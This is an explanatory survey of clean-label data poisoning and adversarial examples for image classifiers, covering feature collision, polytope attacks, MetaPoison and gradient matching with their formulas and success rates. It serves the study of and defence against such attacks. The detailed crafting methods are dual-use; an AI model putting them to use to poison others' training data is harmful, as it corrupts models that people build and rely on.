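# Altering training inputs while keeping their labels: how it moves a classifier's decision boundary, and how it relates to adversarial examples

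## How training data set a decision boundary, and what an adversarial example is

Data poisoning means deliberately altering the examples a machine-learning model learns from in order to change how the trained model behaves. In one variety, called clean-label poisoning, the attacker leaves every label unchanged. For example, an attacker might slightly alter the pixels of a training photograph of a dog and keep the label "dog". Anyone who checks the entry will still see a correctly labelled dog. But a model trained on enough such photographs, sometimes only a handful, can misclassify unaltered pictures.

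An attacker makes an adversarial example by slightly changing an image that a finished model has to classify, leaving the training set alone. Attackers often compute this change with the same algorithm they use to alter training images, and a perturbation made for a finished model can also work as poison when added to training data. Researchers still dispute why, and the answer depends on how a training set determines a model's behaviour.

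### Classifiers, losses and two meanings of "feature"

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. A computer represents a small colour photograph as a list of numbers. If the photograph has 32 by 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue brightness, the list has 3,072 input values. The simplest classifier, a linear one, multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and returns one class if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. A neural network ends with the same kind of calculation, but applies it to the numbers produced by many earlier layers, which are the network's representation of the input.

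During training, a loss function gives each example a penalty, which is high when the model's score favours the wrong label and close to zero when it strongly favours the right one. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights step by step until the total penalty is low. The weights then determine the decision boundary, which is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. For a linear classifier with two classes, these are the inputs whose score is zero. Because the loss depends on both inputs and labels, changing only the inputs still changes the loss, and with it the weights that make it small.

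The word "feature" has different meanings in this literature, which causes some confusion. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) uses it for a single pixel value, so a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) uses it for any function that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry a picture looks. It is clearer to call the single number an "input value" and keep "feature" for a pattern, computed from many input values, that a model can use to predict the label. An attacker can change thousands of input values very slightly and reverse a feature that people cannot see, while leaving intact every feature that a person would notice.

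### Six points on a line

Suppose each input is a single number. The training set has three points of class A, at 0, 1 and 2, and three of class B, at 6, 7 and 8. A maximum-margin classifier, such as a support vector machine, puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest point on either side. Here that is 4, halfway between 2 and 6, so a new input at 3.8 is classified as A.

Suppose someone moves the B point at 6 to 5 and keeps its label. The nearest pair is now 2 and 5, so the boundary moves to 3.5 and the input at 3.8 is classified as B, even though that input hasn't changed. Moving the point at 8 to 7 instead is a change of the same size, but it has no effect because the nearest B point is still the one at 6. Biggio and colleagues call points like the one at 8 "reserve points". They have zero weight in the support vector machine's solution. If an attack point becomes a reserve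 point, the attack stops, because moving the point a little further changes nothing.

A nearest-mean classifier gives different results on the same data. It averages the points of each class and puts the boundary halfway between the averages. On the clean data the averages are 1 and 7, so the boundary is again 4. If 6 becomes 5, the average of class B falls to 6.67 and the boundary moves to 3.83. Changing 8 to 7 has the same effect, because moving any point in the class by the same amount changes the average equally. In both cases the input at 3.8 is still just below the boundary, so it keeps its class.

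So the damage depends on the learner as well as on the altered point, and an attacker who does not know how the victim will train has to guess. Neural networks resemble the maximum-margin case in that an example the network already classifies correctly and with confidence has a loss near zero, so it hardly affects the weights. Unlike the maximum-margin learner, a network computes its own representation of each picture, and two pictures that look identical can have representations far apart. An invisible change of pixels may therefore be enough to produce the equivalent of shifting 6 to 5, or 6 to 3.

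### Why changes too small to see add up

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example in the usual way, as a natural-looking input made by slightly changing a real one, with the change crafted to make the model give the wrong output. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), where they found that they could make such inputs for every network they studied.

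The size of the effect looks less mysterious once one does the sum. Take a linear classifier with 3,072 input values, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and let every weight have size 0.01, some positive and some negative. Let the attacker change each input value by at most 8/255, or about 0.031. This limit is the perturbation budget, usually written ε. Digital images commonly store 256 brightness levels per colour channel, so a budget of 8/255 allows eight steps up or down. The attacker raises every input value that has a positive weight and lowers every one that has a negative weight. Each change adds only 0.0003 to the score, but all 3,072 of them push in the same direction:

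3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

If the attacker picks the signs at random, the contributions mostly cancel. The average shift is zero and its typical size grows with the square root of the number of input values, which gives

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017

Random noise of the same strength changes the score by about a fifty-fifth as much. A change of 0.96 may change the class, depending on how far the score was from zero, but a change of 0.017 rarely will.

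Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) generalized this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. With *n* input values and weights of average size *m*, the aligned perturbation shifts the score by ε*mn*. The shift grows with the number of inputs, while the largest change to any one of them stays at ε. They then applied the idea to neural networks, arguing that these behave fairly linearly over short distances. Their fast gradient sign method uses one backward pass through the network to compute whether raising each input value would raise or lower the loss, then moves each value by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

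With ε at 0.25, the method raised the error rate of a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. That budget is large, but people can still read the digits because they are almost pure black and white. A neural network misclassified 89.4% of the digits perturbed in this way. These results come from 2014 models and a one-step attack. Later attackers mostly use projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps and brings the image back within the budget after each one.

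Szegedy and colleagues had already compared their perturbations with random noise. Their adversarial changes to digit images had a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 and reduced the attacked networks' accuracy to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but a classifier still identified 51% of them correctly.

They also reported what is now called transfer, in which a perturbation computed on one model also fools another trained separately. In their digit experiments, a network of a different size misclassified 20.3% of the images altered to fool one small network, while somewhat stronger random noise caused no errors. With the networks' roles reversed, the rate was only 6.6%. Transfer also occurred between networks trained on two halves of the data with no images in common. The sum above accounts for the size of the effect in any one model, but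 it does not by itself explain why models trained on different images should have aligned weights. Goodfellow and colleagues thought their linear account explained this too, while Ilyas and colleagues propose that separate models learn the same fragile features from the data.

The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on perturbed inputs and recomputes the perturbations against the current model at every step. In Goodfellow and colleagues' version, half of the loss came from clean images and half from perturbed ones. The error rate on perturbed digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same maximum size left the error rate almost unchanged, at 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another, as the sum suggests.

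### One optimisation, and one inside another

Both attacks are optimisation problems, and Biggio and Roli (2017) write them in a common notation in *Wild Patterns*. In the slightly simplified version below, L is the loss, θ the model's weights, y a correct label and δ a perturbation.

| | Adversarial example | Clean-label poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker changes | one test input, x, to x + δ | training inputs x₁ … xₙ, to x₁ + δ₁ … xₙ + δₙ |
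| What stays fixed | the trained weights θ | the labels and the training procedure |
| The problem | choose δ to maximise L(θ; x + δ, y) | choose δ₁ … δₙ to maximise the attacker's objective at θ*, where θ* is the θ that minimises the sum of L(θ; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) |
| The limit | no entry of δ exceeds ε in size | no entry of any δᵢ exceeds ε in size |

To find adversarial examples, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an input that produces a chosen wrong label. Biggio and Roli prefer to limit the size of the change and look for the one within that limit that makes the model most confident in a wrong answer, because an attacker has no reason to stop at an input that barely crosses the boundary.

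A poisoning attacker can have two main objectives. In indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker tries to lower accuracy on test inputs in general, by raising the loss on clean data they have kept aside. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants one chosen test input misclassified and other predictions left unchanged. Definitions of "targeted" vary. Qiu (2022), in *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning*, calls an attack targeted if it forces a particular wrong class, which Biggio and Roli treat as a separate matter.

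*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) sets a budget that lets the attacker alter up to *n* training examples, moving each input value by at most ε and each label by at most a separate limit. When the label limit is zero, the attack is clean-label. Qiu's definition instead requires that the altered examples still appear correctly labelled to a human expert. The two definitions agree when ε is small but can differ when it is large, since an attacker could keep the label "dog" and turn the picture into a cat.

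Of the two attacks in the table, poisoning a training image is much harder to optimise than crafting an adversarial example. To improve an adversarial example, the attacker needs to know how the loss changes with each pixel, which one backward pass computes. To improve a poisoned training image, the attacker needs to know how each pixel changes the weights that training will produce, and how those weights change the objective. Each trial value of the poison therefore requires a complete new training run. Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem, an optimisation with another optimisation inside it.

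The training problem for simple models has a single best solution, which satisfies a set of equations (roughly, that the slope of the loss is zero). The attacker can replace the inner optimisation with these equations, which leaves an ordinary problem with one level. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) does this for logistic regression, a linear classifier that returns probabilities. It fixes the labels of the poison in advance and lets the inputs vary.

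The same method fails with a deep network. The formula for how the weights respond to a changed training pixel requires inverting a table of second derivatives that has a row and a column for every weight, so ten million weights would give a table of a hundred trillion entries. The formula also assumes that training ends at one well-defined minimum. A deep network's loss has many low points, and which one training reaches depends on the random starting weights and the order of the images. An attacker could treat training as one long calculation and differentiate through its thousands of steps, but would have to repeat this for every small adjustment of the poison. Biggio and Roli judged the closed-form gradients impractical for deep networks because they require too much computation and are unstable. Their own proposal, which runs the learning procedure backwards to recover the gradient,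 needs less computation, but their example is a linear classifier trained on 200 digits.

An exact solution is still far off. This year, Sosnin and colleagues expressed the altered data, every training step and the final test as a single problem and gave it to a commercial solver. Their models had one linear layer, and their largest training set had 320 examples. In one experiment, on 100 two-dimensional points, the attacker could only flip labels, which is simpler than moving inputs. Within an hour, the solver could prove that it had found the worst possible attack only for up to five flips.

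Attackers of deep networks therefore solve an easier problem instead of the true one. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) attributes the appeal of heuristic attacks to the amount of computation the true problem requires. One heuristic is to train a model on clean data, freeze it, and perturb the training images to raise its loss. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026), a survey, notes that adversarial examples are made by solving this same problem. The heuristic removes the inner optimisation, and the attacker hopes that images which fool the frozen model will also mislead a new model trained on them. A related method perturbs the images to lower the training loss instead. Surprisingly, this can also ruin a model, and any explanation has to account for that.

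In this kind of poisoning attack, the attacker computes the perturbations on one model, the crafting model, and someone later trains another, the victim model, on the altered data. Even if both have the same architecture, the victim starts from different random weights. Poisoning therefore nearly always relies on the perturbations transferring from the crafting model to the victim, whereas someone making adversarial examples may have access to the target model itself.

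### From worm filters to image classifiers

Both attacks were studied on other classifiers before neural networks. Biggio and Roli date the field's earliest work to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that spammers could evade linear spam filters with a few changes of wording. A spammer would misspell words that the filter associated with spam or add words typical of honest mail, starting with the words that had the largest weights. The filter adds up weighted words in the same way that the classifier in the image case adds up weighted pixels.

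Attacks on the training data followed within two years. Newsome, Karp and Song (2006), in *Paragraph*, studied systems that learn to recognise internet worms, programs that spread by copying themselves from machine to machine. Such a system collects samples of a worm and derives a signature from them. They described an adversary they called "delusive", who obstructs the learning while supplying only correctly labelled samples. Every sample really is the worm, but the worm's author has added material to it.

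Newsome and colleagues described a "red herring" attack on a learner that builds its signature from all the byte strings that occur in every captured sample. The attacker prepares α meaningless strings and includes each of them in each copy of the worm with probability *p*. After *s* captures, about α*p*ˢ of these strings have appeared in every sample, so the learner includes them in its signature. A new copy that lacks any one of them escapes detection. The expected share of escapes is 1 − *p* raised to the power α*p*ˢ. With 400 strings, a probability of 0.99 and 100 captured samples, this is about 77%. In their analysis, the attack let a worm infect 33% of vulnerable machines, when the system could otherwise have stopped it at 0.5%. They also described another type of attack, in which the worm carries strings typical of harmless traffic, so that no signature can separate the two without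 many errors. This setting is easier for the attacker than images are, because the attacker doesn't have to hide the added strings from people.

In 2012, Biggio and colleagues used gradients to design a training point that would harm a support vector machine. They added the point to 100 training digits and moved it, step by step, in the direction that most increased the error on held-out digits. In the runs they show, the error rate rose from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attack point starts as a copy of a digit from one class with the label of the other, so this is not a clean-label attack, though it is sometimes cited as one and Qiu's survey classes it that way. For example, a 7 is labelled "1", and the optimisation then straightens its lower stroke until it looks more like a 1. Part of the rise in error comes from the false label alone. The experiment shows that altering the input adds a good deal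 to the effect of a false label, but it doesn't show how much an attacker could achieve with correct labels.

Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples a year later while pursuing a different aim. According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to understand what neural networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change that would move an image from one class to another. They expected the object or its background to change visibly, but the changes they found were barely visible. Biggio's group was using gradients to evade malware detectors, and independently published similar attacks on neural networks in 2013.

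### Three explanations and where they part

None of this early work settles why training on barely altered, correctly labelled images can mislead a neural network. Researchers currently offer three explanations.

The first attack is similar to the example of the six points on the line. The attacker alters a few training images so that the network's representations of them are close to its representation of a chosen test image. As the network learns to fit the altered images' labels, the decision boundary moves past the test image.

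On another account, which builds on the work of Ilyas and colleagues, the effect comes from the content of the perturbation. Natural images contain non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. A perturbation that makes a trained model classify a dog as a cat adds real cat features to the image. A new model trained on such images with the label "dog" learns to associate those features with dogs, and so misclassifies real cats.

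The third explanation is that a network will use any simple pattern that goes with the label, even one without such content, as the worm filter did with its meaningless strings. If every training image contains such a pattern, the network may learn little else. Researchers call a data set altered this way unlearnable.

Experiments can test three points on which the accounts differ. The first is whether the perturbation must contain features of a real class. It must under the account based on non-robust features, while an arbitrary pattern would work as a shortcut. The second is whether adversarial training, which protects a finished model from adversarial examples, also protects a model from poisoned data. It should if both attacks exploit the same fragile features. The third is how many images must be altered. A few well-placed images might be enough to move a boundary past one test image,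 but a network should stop relying on a shortcut if a fair number of clean images remain from which it can learn the real features.

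## First view: a few altered points move the boundary past a chosen image

An adversarial example and a targeted poisoning attack can both put an image on the wrong side of a decision boundary. On the geometric view, the only difference is that an adversarial perturbation moves the image across a fixed boundary, while poisoning moves the boundary and leaves the image unchanged.

An attacker's circumstances usually determine whether they can move the image or the boundary. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, give the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's mail. The retailer can't edit the competitor's messages, which rules out adversarial examples, but can email people whose inboxes supply the filter's training data. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, place backdoor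 attacks between data poisoning and adversarial examples. In a backdoor attack, the attacker puts a trigger, often a small patch, into some training images and later adds the same trigger to any test image the model should get wrong.

| | Adversarial example | Targeted clean-label poisoning | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the attacker alter training images? | No | Yes, a small share | Yes, a small share |
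| Can the attacker alter the test image? | Yes, slightly | No | Yes, by adding the trigger |
| Must the attacker choose the test image before training? | No | Yes | No |

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, write that targeted poisoning is harder than attacking a fixed boundary, partly because the attacker has to anticipate a boundary that won't exist until the victim trains the classifier.

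### How one training pixel affects one prediction

In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) used influence functions to estimate how much a small change to one training input changes the loss on one test input. Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s and 1980s to estimate how a fitted model would change if one data point changed, without refitting it.

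Let R(θ) be the average loss over n training examples, and let θ̂ be the weights that minimise it. The slope of R at θ̂ is zero. Now replace one training input x with x + δ and keep its label y. One term of the average changes, so the new weights, θ̂ + Δ, satisfy

∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + (1/n) [∇θL(θ̂ + Δ; x + δ, y) − ∇θL(θ̂ + Δ; x, y)] = 0

If the changes are small, the first term is about HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of R with respect to the weights. The bracket is about Mδ, where M = ∇x∇θL(θ̂; x, y) is the mixed derivative of the training loss. It has a row for every weight and a column for every input value. Each entry gives the rate at which that input value changes the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. So

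HΔ + (1/n) Mδ ≈ 0, and therefore Δ ≈ −(1/n) H⁻¹Mδ

This is the shift in the weights. To get the change in the loss on a test input t with correct label c, multiply the shift by the slope of that loss:

change in loss on t ≈ −(1/n) ∇θL(θ̂; t, c)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇x∇θL(θ̂; x, y) δ

Koh and Liang estimate the effect of altering a training example by moving a small share of weight from the original example to the altered one, then setting that share to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples.

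The earlier nearest-mean classifier can be used to check this formula. The average of the class B points 6, 7 and 8 is the θ that minimises the mean of ½(θ − x)². For this loss, H is 1 and M is −1. Lowering the point at 6 by one gives Δ = −(1/3) × 1 × (−1) × (−1) = −1/3, which moves the average from 7 to 6.67, as before.

For an adversarial example the corresponding formula is much shorter, because the weights don't change:

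change in loss on t ≈ ∇xL(θ̂; t, c)ᵀ δ

Both formulas give the attacker one number per input value, and the attacker moves each value in the direction that raises the loss. A training pixel affects the loss on the test image only through the weights, so the longer formula has a factor for each stage. The mixed derivative measures how changing the pixel changes the gradient of the training image's loss with respect to the weights. The inverse Hessian converts that change into a shift in the weights, which is smaller when the rest of the data constrains them more tightly. The test gradient then converts the shift into a change in the loss on t. The formula includes 1/n because the training image is one of n images in the average loss.

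Koh and Liang also give a formula for the influence of a whole training example in logistic regression, which grows with the example's loss. They note that for continuous inputs, their attack is mathematically equivalent to the one Biggio's group used against support vector machines.

H is far too large to invert in a deep network, so Koh and Liang approximate the product of H⁻¹ and the test gradient directly. They do this through repeated calculations, each of which takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient, and they can reuse the product for every training image. The derivation still assumes a smooth training loss with a single minimum.

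### Dogs and fish

For their experiment, Koh and Liang chose a setting where the assumption roughly holds. They took Inception v3, a pretrained image network, and froze every layer except the last. Training only the last layer amounts to logistic regression on the network's representations. They trained the model to distinguish dogs from fish using 900 photographs of each, and it classified 591 of 600 test photographs correctly.

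For each of those 591 test photographs, they tried to alter one training photograph so that the retrained model would misclassify it. They moved every pixel value a small step in the direction given by the sign of the influence formula, brought the image back within the limit, retrained the last layer, and repeated this up to 100 times. Apart from the retraining, the procedure matches the iterated sign-gradient methods for making adversarial examples.

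Altering one of the 1,800 training photographs flipped the prediction for 335 of the 591 test images (57%). With two altered photographs the share rose to 77%, and with ten the attack failed on only one test image. Each test image had its own altered training set. A separate attack targeted 30 pictures of the first author's dog at once, and altering one training photograph changed the model's prediction on 16 of them. That photograph showed both a dog and a fish, and the model was less confident about it than about any other training image, so it had a high loss and a lot of influence.

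The changes were too small to see. Koh and Liang required each altered photograph to keep the same 8-bit representation as the original. Taken literally, this means that rounding its pixels to whole brightness levels would restore the original. Shafahi and colleagues instead describe the limit as two levels out of 255.

Koh and Liang's distance measurements support the geometric view better than the success rates do. In pixel space, the altered photographs moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class. In the network's representation, they moved by about as much as the average distance there. An invisible change therefore moved a training point far in the space where the last layer draws its boundary. Koh and Liang also found that the attack pushed training images in directions in which the other images varied little. In those directions,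 the rest of the data constrains the boundary only weakly, and the inverse Hessian is large. They expected the attack to become harder with more training examples.

Later tests cast doubt on the formula for deeper networks. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) compares several architectures and data sets. The estimates were fairly accurate for small networks, often wrong for deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50, and highly imprecise for models trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. Their accuracy also varied with the training settings and the choice of test image. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) considered the cause still unclear and re-examined how researchers validate the estimates.

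None of this affects the 57%, because Koh and Liang retrained the last layer each time and counted the predictions that flipped. But it does mean the formula may be a poor guide when a victim trains a whole deep network. Later attackers addressed that case.

*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) describes a different problem, in which a small change to the test image can change which training images appear to have influenced the classifier's prediction. This sensitivity also comes from a mixed derivative of the loss with respect to inputs and weights, but taken at the test image. In a simple network, the sensitivity increases with the number of input values, as does the effect of an adversarial perturbation.

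### Feature collision

Shafahi and colleagues found an attack that needs no Hessian and no retraining while the attacker computes the poison. They called it feature collision. The attacker picks a target t, the test image that the model should misclassify, and a base b, an ordinary image from the class that the model should assign to t. Let f(x) be the network's representation of an image x. The poison p is then the image x that minimises

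‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term is the distance between the two representations, and the second is the distance from the base image in pixels. The search starts at b. Each round takes a gradient step that brings the representation closer to the target's, then moves the pixels part of the way back towards b. A larger β keeps the poison closer to the base. The final image looks like the base, and a person will label it as the base's class, but its representation is close to the target's.

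Suppose the victim trains the last layer, and the six points on the line are now representations, with class A at 0, 1 and 2, class B at 6, 7 and 8, and the target at 3. The boundary is at 4, so the model puts the target in class A. The attacker takes an image from class B, alters its pixels until its representation is 3.1, and adds it to the training set with its correct label, B. The nearest points of opposite classes are now 2 and 3.1, so the maximum-margin boundary moves to 2.55, which puts the target on the B side. Training doesn't correct this, because the target isn't in the training set.

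The condition is similar in more dimensions. The target ends up in the base's class if its representation is closer to the poison's representation than the new boundary is.

The poison is itself an adversarial example. The last layer receives only the representation, and the poison's is nearly the same as the target's. Before retraining, the model therefore gives the two images almost the same score and puts the poison in the target's class, although to a person it looks like the base image b. This fits the usual definition, with b as the natural image and the target's class as the wrong answer. The poison is harder to make than an ordinary adversarial example, which only has to cross the boundary somewhere, because it has to closely match the target on every number in the representation (2,048 of them in Inception v3).

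In an appendix, Shafahi and colleagues note that poisoning and adversarial examples both aim to get one particular input misclassified, but only with adversarial examples can the attacker alter that input. In their conclusion, they compare training on the poison to adversarial training, since the victim trains on an adversarial example with its correct label. They say this makes the model more robust to base-class images altered to imitate the target, but has the side effect of making it misclassify the real target.

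Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on a frozen network, using the same network and dog-and-fish task as Koh and Liang. They targeted each of 1,099 test images in turn, adding one poison image to the training set each time. The retrained model misclassified the target in every case, with a median confidence of 99.6%. Accuracy on other test images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%. The attack also succeeded every time when no pixel value could change by more than two levels out of 255.

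They also measured how far the boundary rotated. The weights of a linear layer determine the direction of its boundary, so the rotation can be found by comparing the weights after clean and poisoned training. Adding one poisoned image rotated the boundary by 23 degrees on average. This is the most direct evidence for the geometric view because it measures the movement that the view predicts.

The perfect score is partly due to the set-up. The last layer had 2,048 weights and was trained on only 1,801 images, so it could fit every image exactly, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues warn that attacks on such models won't always succeed.

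### When the whole network trains

By contrast, the attack failed when Shafahi and colleagues let every layer change. They took a small network already trained on clean data from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They then continued training all its layers with one poisoned frog image added, aimed at a picture of an airplane. The last layer's boundary barely moved.

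Plots of the representations explained the failure. Before retraining, the poison lay on top of the target, as intended. Afterwards, it was back among the frogs, while the target was still among the airplanes. The collision had depended on a flaw in the early layers, which gave the two pictures similar representations. Training on the poison with its correct label repaired that flaw.

To stop the network from separating the images, Shafahi and colleagues blended the target into each base image at 20% or 30% opacity and used many base images instead of one. With 50 poisons, about 60% of attacks in a bird-and-dog test succeeded. In the airplane test, 53% succeeded against randomly chosen targets and 70% against airplanes that the model had classified correctly but with low confidence. The attack needed the optimisation, the variety of base images and the blending together.

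Blended images fit the term "clean-label" only loosely. At 30% opacity, a pixel value can change by up to 76 levels out of 255, while a common perturbation budget allows only eight. Shafahi and colleagues say that people don't notice the overlay for some targets, but Geiping and colleagues class such watermarking as easy to detect.

Even when this attack succeeded, the boundary in the last layer rotated by only fractions of a degree. Instead, the target's representation moved into the other class, along with those of the poisons.

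In pixel space, the boundary must have crossed the target, because the target's pixels are the same and its class has changed. But this is true of any successful attack that leaves the target image unaltered, so it doesn't explain how the attack works. In representation space, where the claim could be false, it is accurate for a frozen network but not for this network. In both cases, the altered images changed the weights, and the new weights give the target another class.

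### Surrounding the target

Feature collision also requires the attacker to know the victim's network, because two images whose representations coincide in one network may be far apart in another. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, lists this requirement as the method's main limitation and adds that the attack's effect gradually wears off if the victim later retrains the model on clean data. Zhu and colleagues found that trying to force a collision in several networks at once often leaves visible traces of the target in the poison. In one of their examples, pictures of a hook acquired the outline of a fish.

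Their alternative relies on a fact about linear classifiers. If the target's representation is a weighted average of the representations of several poison images with the same label, with nonnegative weights that add up to one, then a linear classifier's score for the target is the same weighted average of its scores for the poisons. For example, if three poisons score 1, 3 and 2 in favour of the class "ship", and the target is half the first plus a quarter of each of the others, the target scores 0.5 + 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.75 and is also classified as a ship. Geometrically, the target lies inside the convex polytope whose corners are the poisons, and any linear classifier that puts every corner in one class puts the whole interior there too.

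Zhu and colleagues also prove the converse. If the target lies outside the polytope, a flat boundary drawn between the target and the polytope's closest point gives a linear classifier that labels all the poisons correctly but puts the target in another class. An attacker who doesn't know the last layer's weights can therefore be sure of the outcome if and only if the poisons surround the target. The poisons can stay much farther from the target than in a collision. The guarantee holds only if the target is also inside the polytope in the victim's own representation, which the attacker can't check.

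In tests of the polytope attack, five altered ship images among 500 training images were meant to make a classifier label a particular frog image as a ship. The attackers used a group of models to compute the alterations, then tried the altered images on victim models with frozen layers, including two architectures outside that group. Feature collision, extended to work on the same group, never succeeded more than half the time. The polytope attack succeeded about half the time or more against most victim models.

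The attack almost never worked when every layer of the victim network was trained. Zhu and colleagues recovered success rates above 60%, on architectures they had also used to craft the altered images, by surrounding the target at several depths of the network instead of only at the last representation. The attack remained weak against GoogLeNet, whose design was less similar to those architectures.

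Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, noticed that the attacker's loss is already zero once the target is just inside the polytope, so nothing moves the target further in. A slightly different network may then put it outside again. They gave the poisons equal weights in the average, so that the target has to sit at their centre. Only the average of the poisons has to reach the target, whereas feature collision requires every poison to reach it. Using equal weights also removed the search for the best weights, which had taken about 15 of the 17 hours needed to compute five poisons.

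On average, the new attack's success rate was 7.44% higher than the older one's against frozen networks and 26.75% higher when the victims fine-tuned every layer. It also ran about 11 or 12 times as fast. Aghakhani and colleagues also placed several photographs of one object together at the centre, and the attack then worked on about half of the unused photographs of that object.

### Steering the weights

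All the victims so far started from a pretrained network. A victim who starts from random weights has no representation yet for the attacker to target, so *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) returned to the bilevel problem. It differentiated through two training steps, whereas others had tried 60 to 200 for deep networks.

The attacker starts with a partly trained network, takes two ordinary training steps on data that includes the poisons, and measures the adversarial loss, which is the loss on the target computed as if the attacker's chosen label were correct. A low value means success. The attacker then computes how each poison pixel affected that loss through the two steps, and adjusts the pixels to lower it.

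Poisons computed on a single network worked only for that network at that moment in its training. Huang and colleagues averaged over 24 networks at different stages of training and regularly restarted them from new random weights. They wanted a poison that would push the victim network's weights in a direction useful to the attacker whenever the network trained on it.

The connection with Koh and Liang becomes clear if one looks ahead by a single step of size α. The weights after the step are θ − α∇R(θ), and a change δ in one of the n training images changes them by −(α/n)Mδ, where M is the mixed derivative from before. The effect on the target's loss is

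−(α/n) ∇θL(t)ᵀ ∇x∇θL(x) δ

This is the influence formula with the step size α in place of the inverse Hessian. It estimates the weights after the next training step and no longer requires training to have a single, well-defined end point.

Huang and colleagues limited the additive change to each pixel value to 8 out of 255 and also allowed a slight shift of colours. When the victim networks were fine-tuned from an existing network, altering about 25 of the 50,000 images was enough to succeed in every trial, without a watermark. They then trained victim networks from random weights, six for each of ten target birds. With 1% of the training images altered, success rates ranged from 40% to 90% across architectures and pairs of classes. Feature collision never succeeded in the same test on dogs and birds.

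Their poisons didn't collide with the target. In the fine-tuning experiment, the representations of the poisoned dogs weren't among the birds, yet after training the target bird had moved over to the dogs. Huang and colleagues also made models misclassify a bird by altering only other birds, which worked in all their trials. That result can't be explained by a wrongly placed neighbour pulling the target into its own class. However, it took a much larger intervention, altering 10% of CIFAR-10, which is the share that birds make up.

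*Witches' Brew*, by Geiping and colleagues, achieves a similar result with much less computation, using a method called gradient matching. If nobody checked the labels, an attacker could add the target to the training set with the wrong label, and every training step would then lower the adversarial loss. A clean-label attacker can't do that, but can alter correctly labelled images so that they push the weights in the same direction as the mislabelled target would.

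Let a be the gradient of the adversarial loss with respect to the weights, and let g be the sum of the gradients from the poison images. A small training step along −g changes the adversarial loss by roughly −α(a · g), so it falls whenever the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. The attacker takes a network trained on clean data, keeps its weights fixed, and alters the images to minimise

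1 − (a · g) / (‖a‖ ‖g‖)

This expression is zero when the gradients point in the same direction. It doesn't depend on their lengths, which vary too much during training to match. The mixed derivative appears again when we differentiate a · g with respect to a poison pixel.

Geiping and colleagues prove that if the gradient of the whole training loss stays aligned with a, the gradient of the adversarial loss, and the steps are small enough, ordinary training lowers the adversarial loss at every step. The attacker can't guarantee that alignment because they compute the poisons at only one setting of the weights. But in the networks Geiping and colleagues measured, the average alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data, while on clean data it became negative after an early phase.

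To compare the methods, they altered 1% of CIFAR-10 and trained the victim networks from random weights. For feature collision and Bullseye Polytope, they used their own procedure and changed only the quantity it minimised. For MetaPoison, they used the full original method. They limited the alterations to 32 levels for the small network and 16 for the deeper one.

| Method | Six-layer network | ResNet-18 (18 layers) |
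|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86.25% | 90.00% |
| MetaPoison | 35.00% | 42.50% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 78.75% | 3.75% |
| Feature collision | 52.50% | 1.25% |

Each figure comes from ten pairs of poison and target, with eight victims per pair, so differences of a few points mean little. The two representation-based methods collapse by far more than that in the deeper network. This fits what Shafahi and colleagues saw, since a network with more capacity can more easily learn to tell the poison from the target. The pattern may not always hold, because Aghakhani and colleagues cite a benchmark on TinyImageNet, another image collection, in which Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 44% of trials from random weights, ahead of gradient matching.

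Gradient matching was also the first of these attacks to work on ImageNet with victims trained from scratch. It took less than four hours on a graphics processor, while Geiping and colleagues estimated that MetaPoison would take more than 500 days. With 0.05% of the images altered by at most eight levels, a newly trained ResNet-18 misclassified the target in 80% of cases. Each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes holds about 0.1% of the images, and the attacker takes all the poisons from one class, so 0.05% is roughly half of that class. In CIFAR-10, 1% is 500 images, or a tenth of one class. The attacks on networks trained from scratch used hundreds of altered images, whereas a handful is enough to move the boundary of a frozen network.

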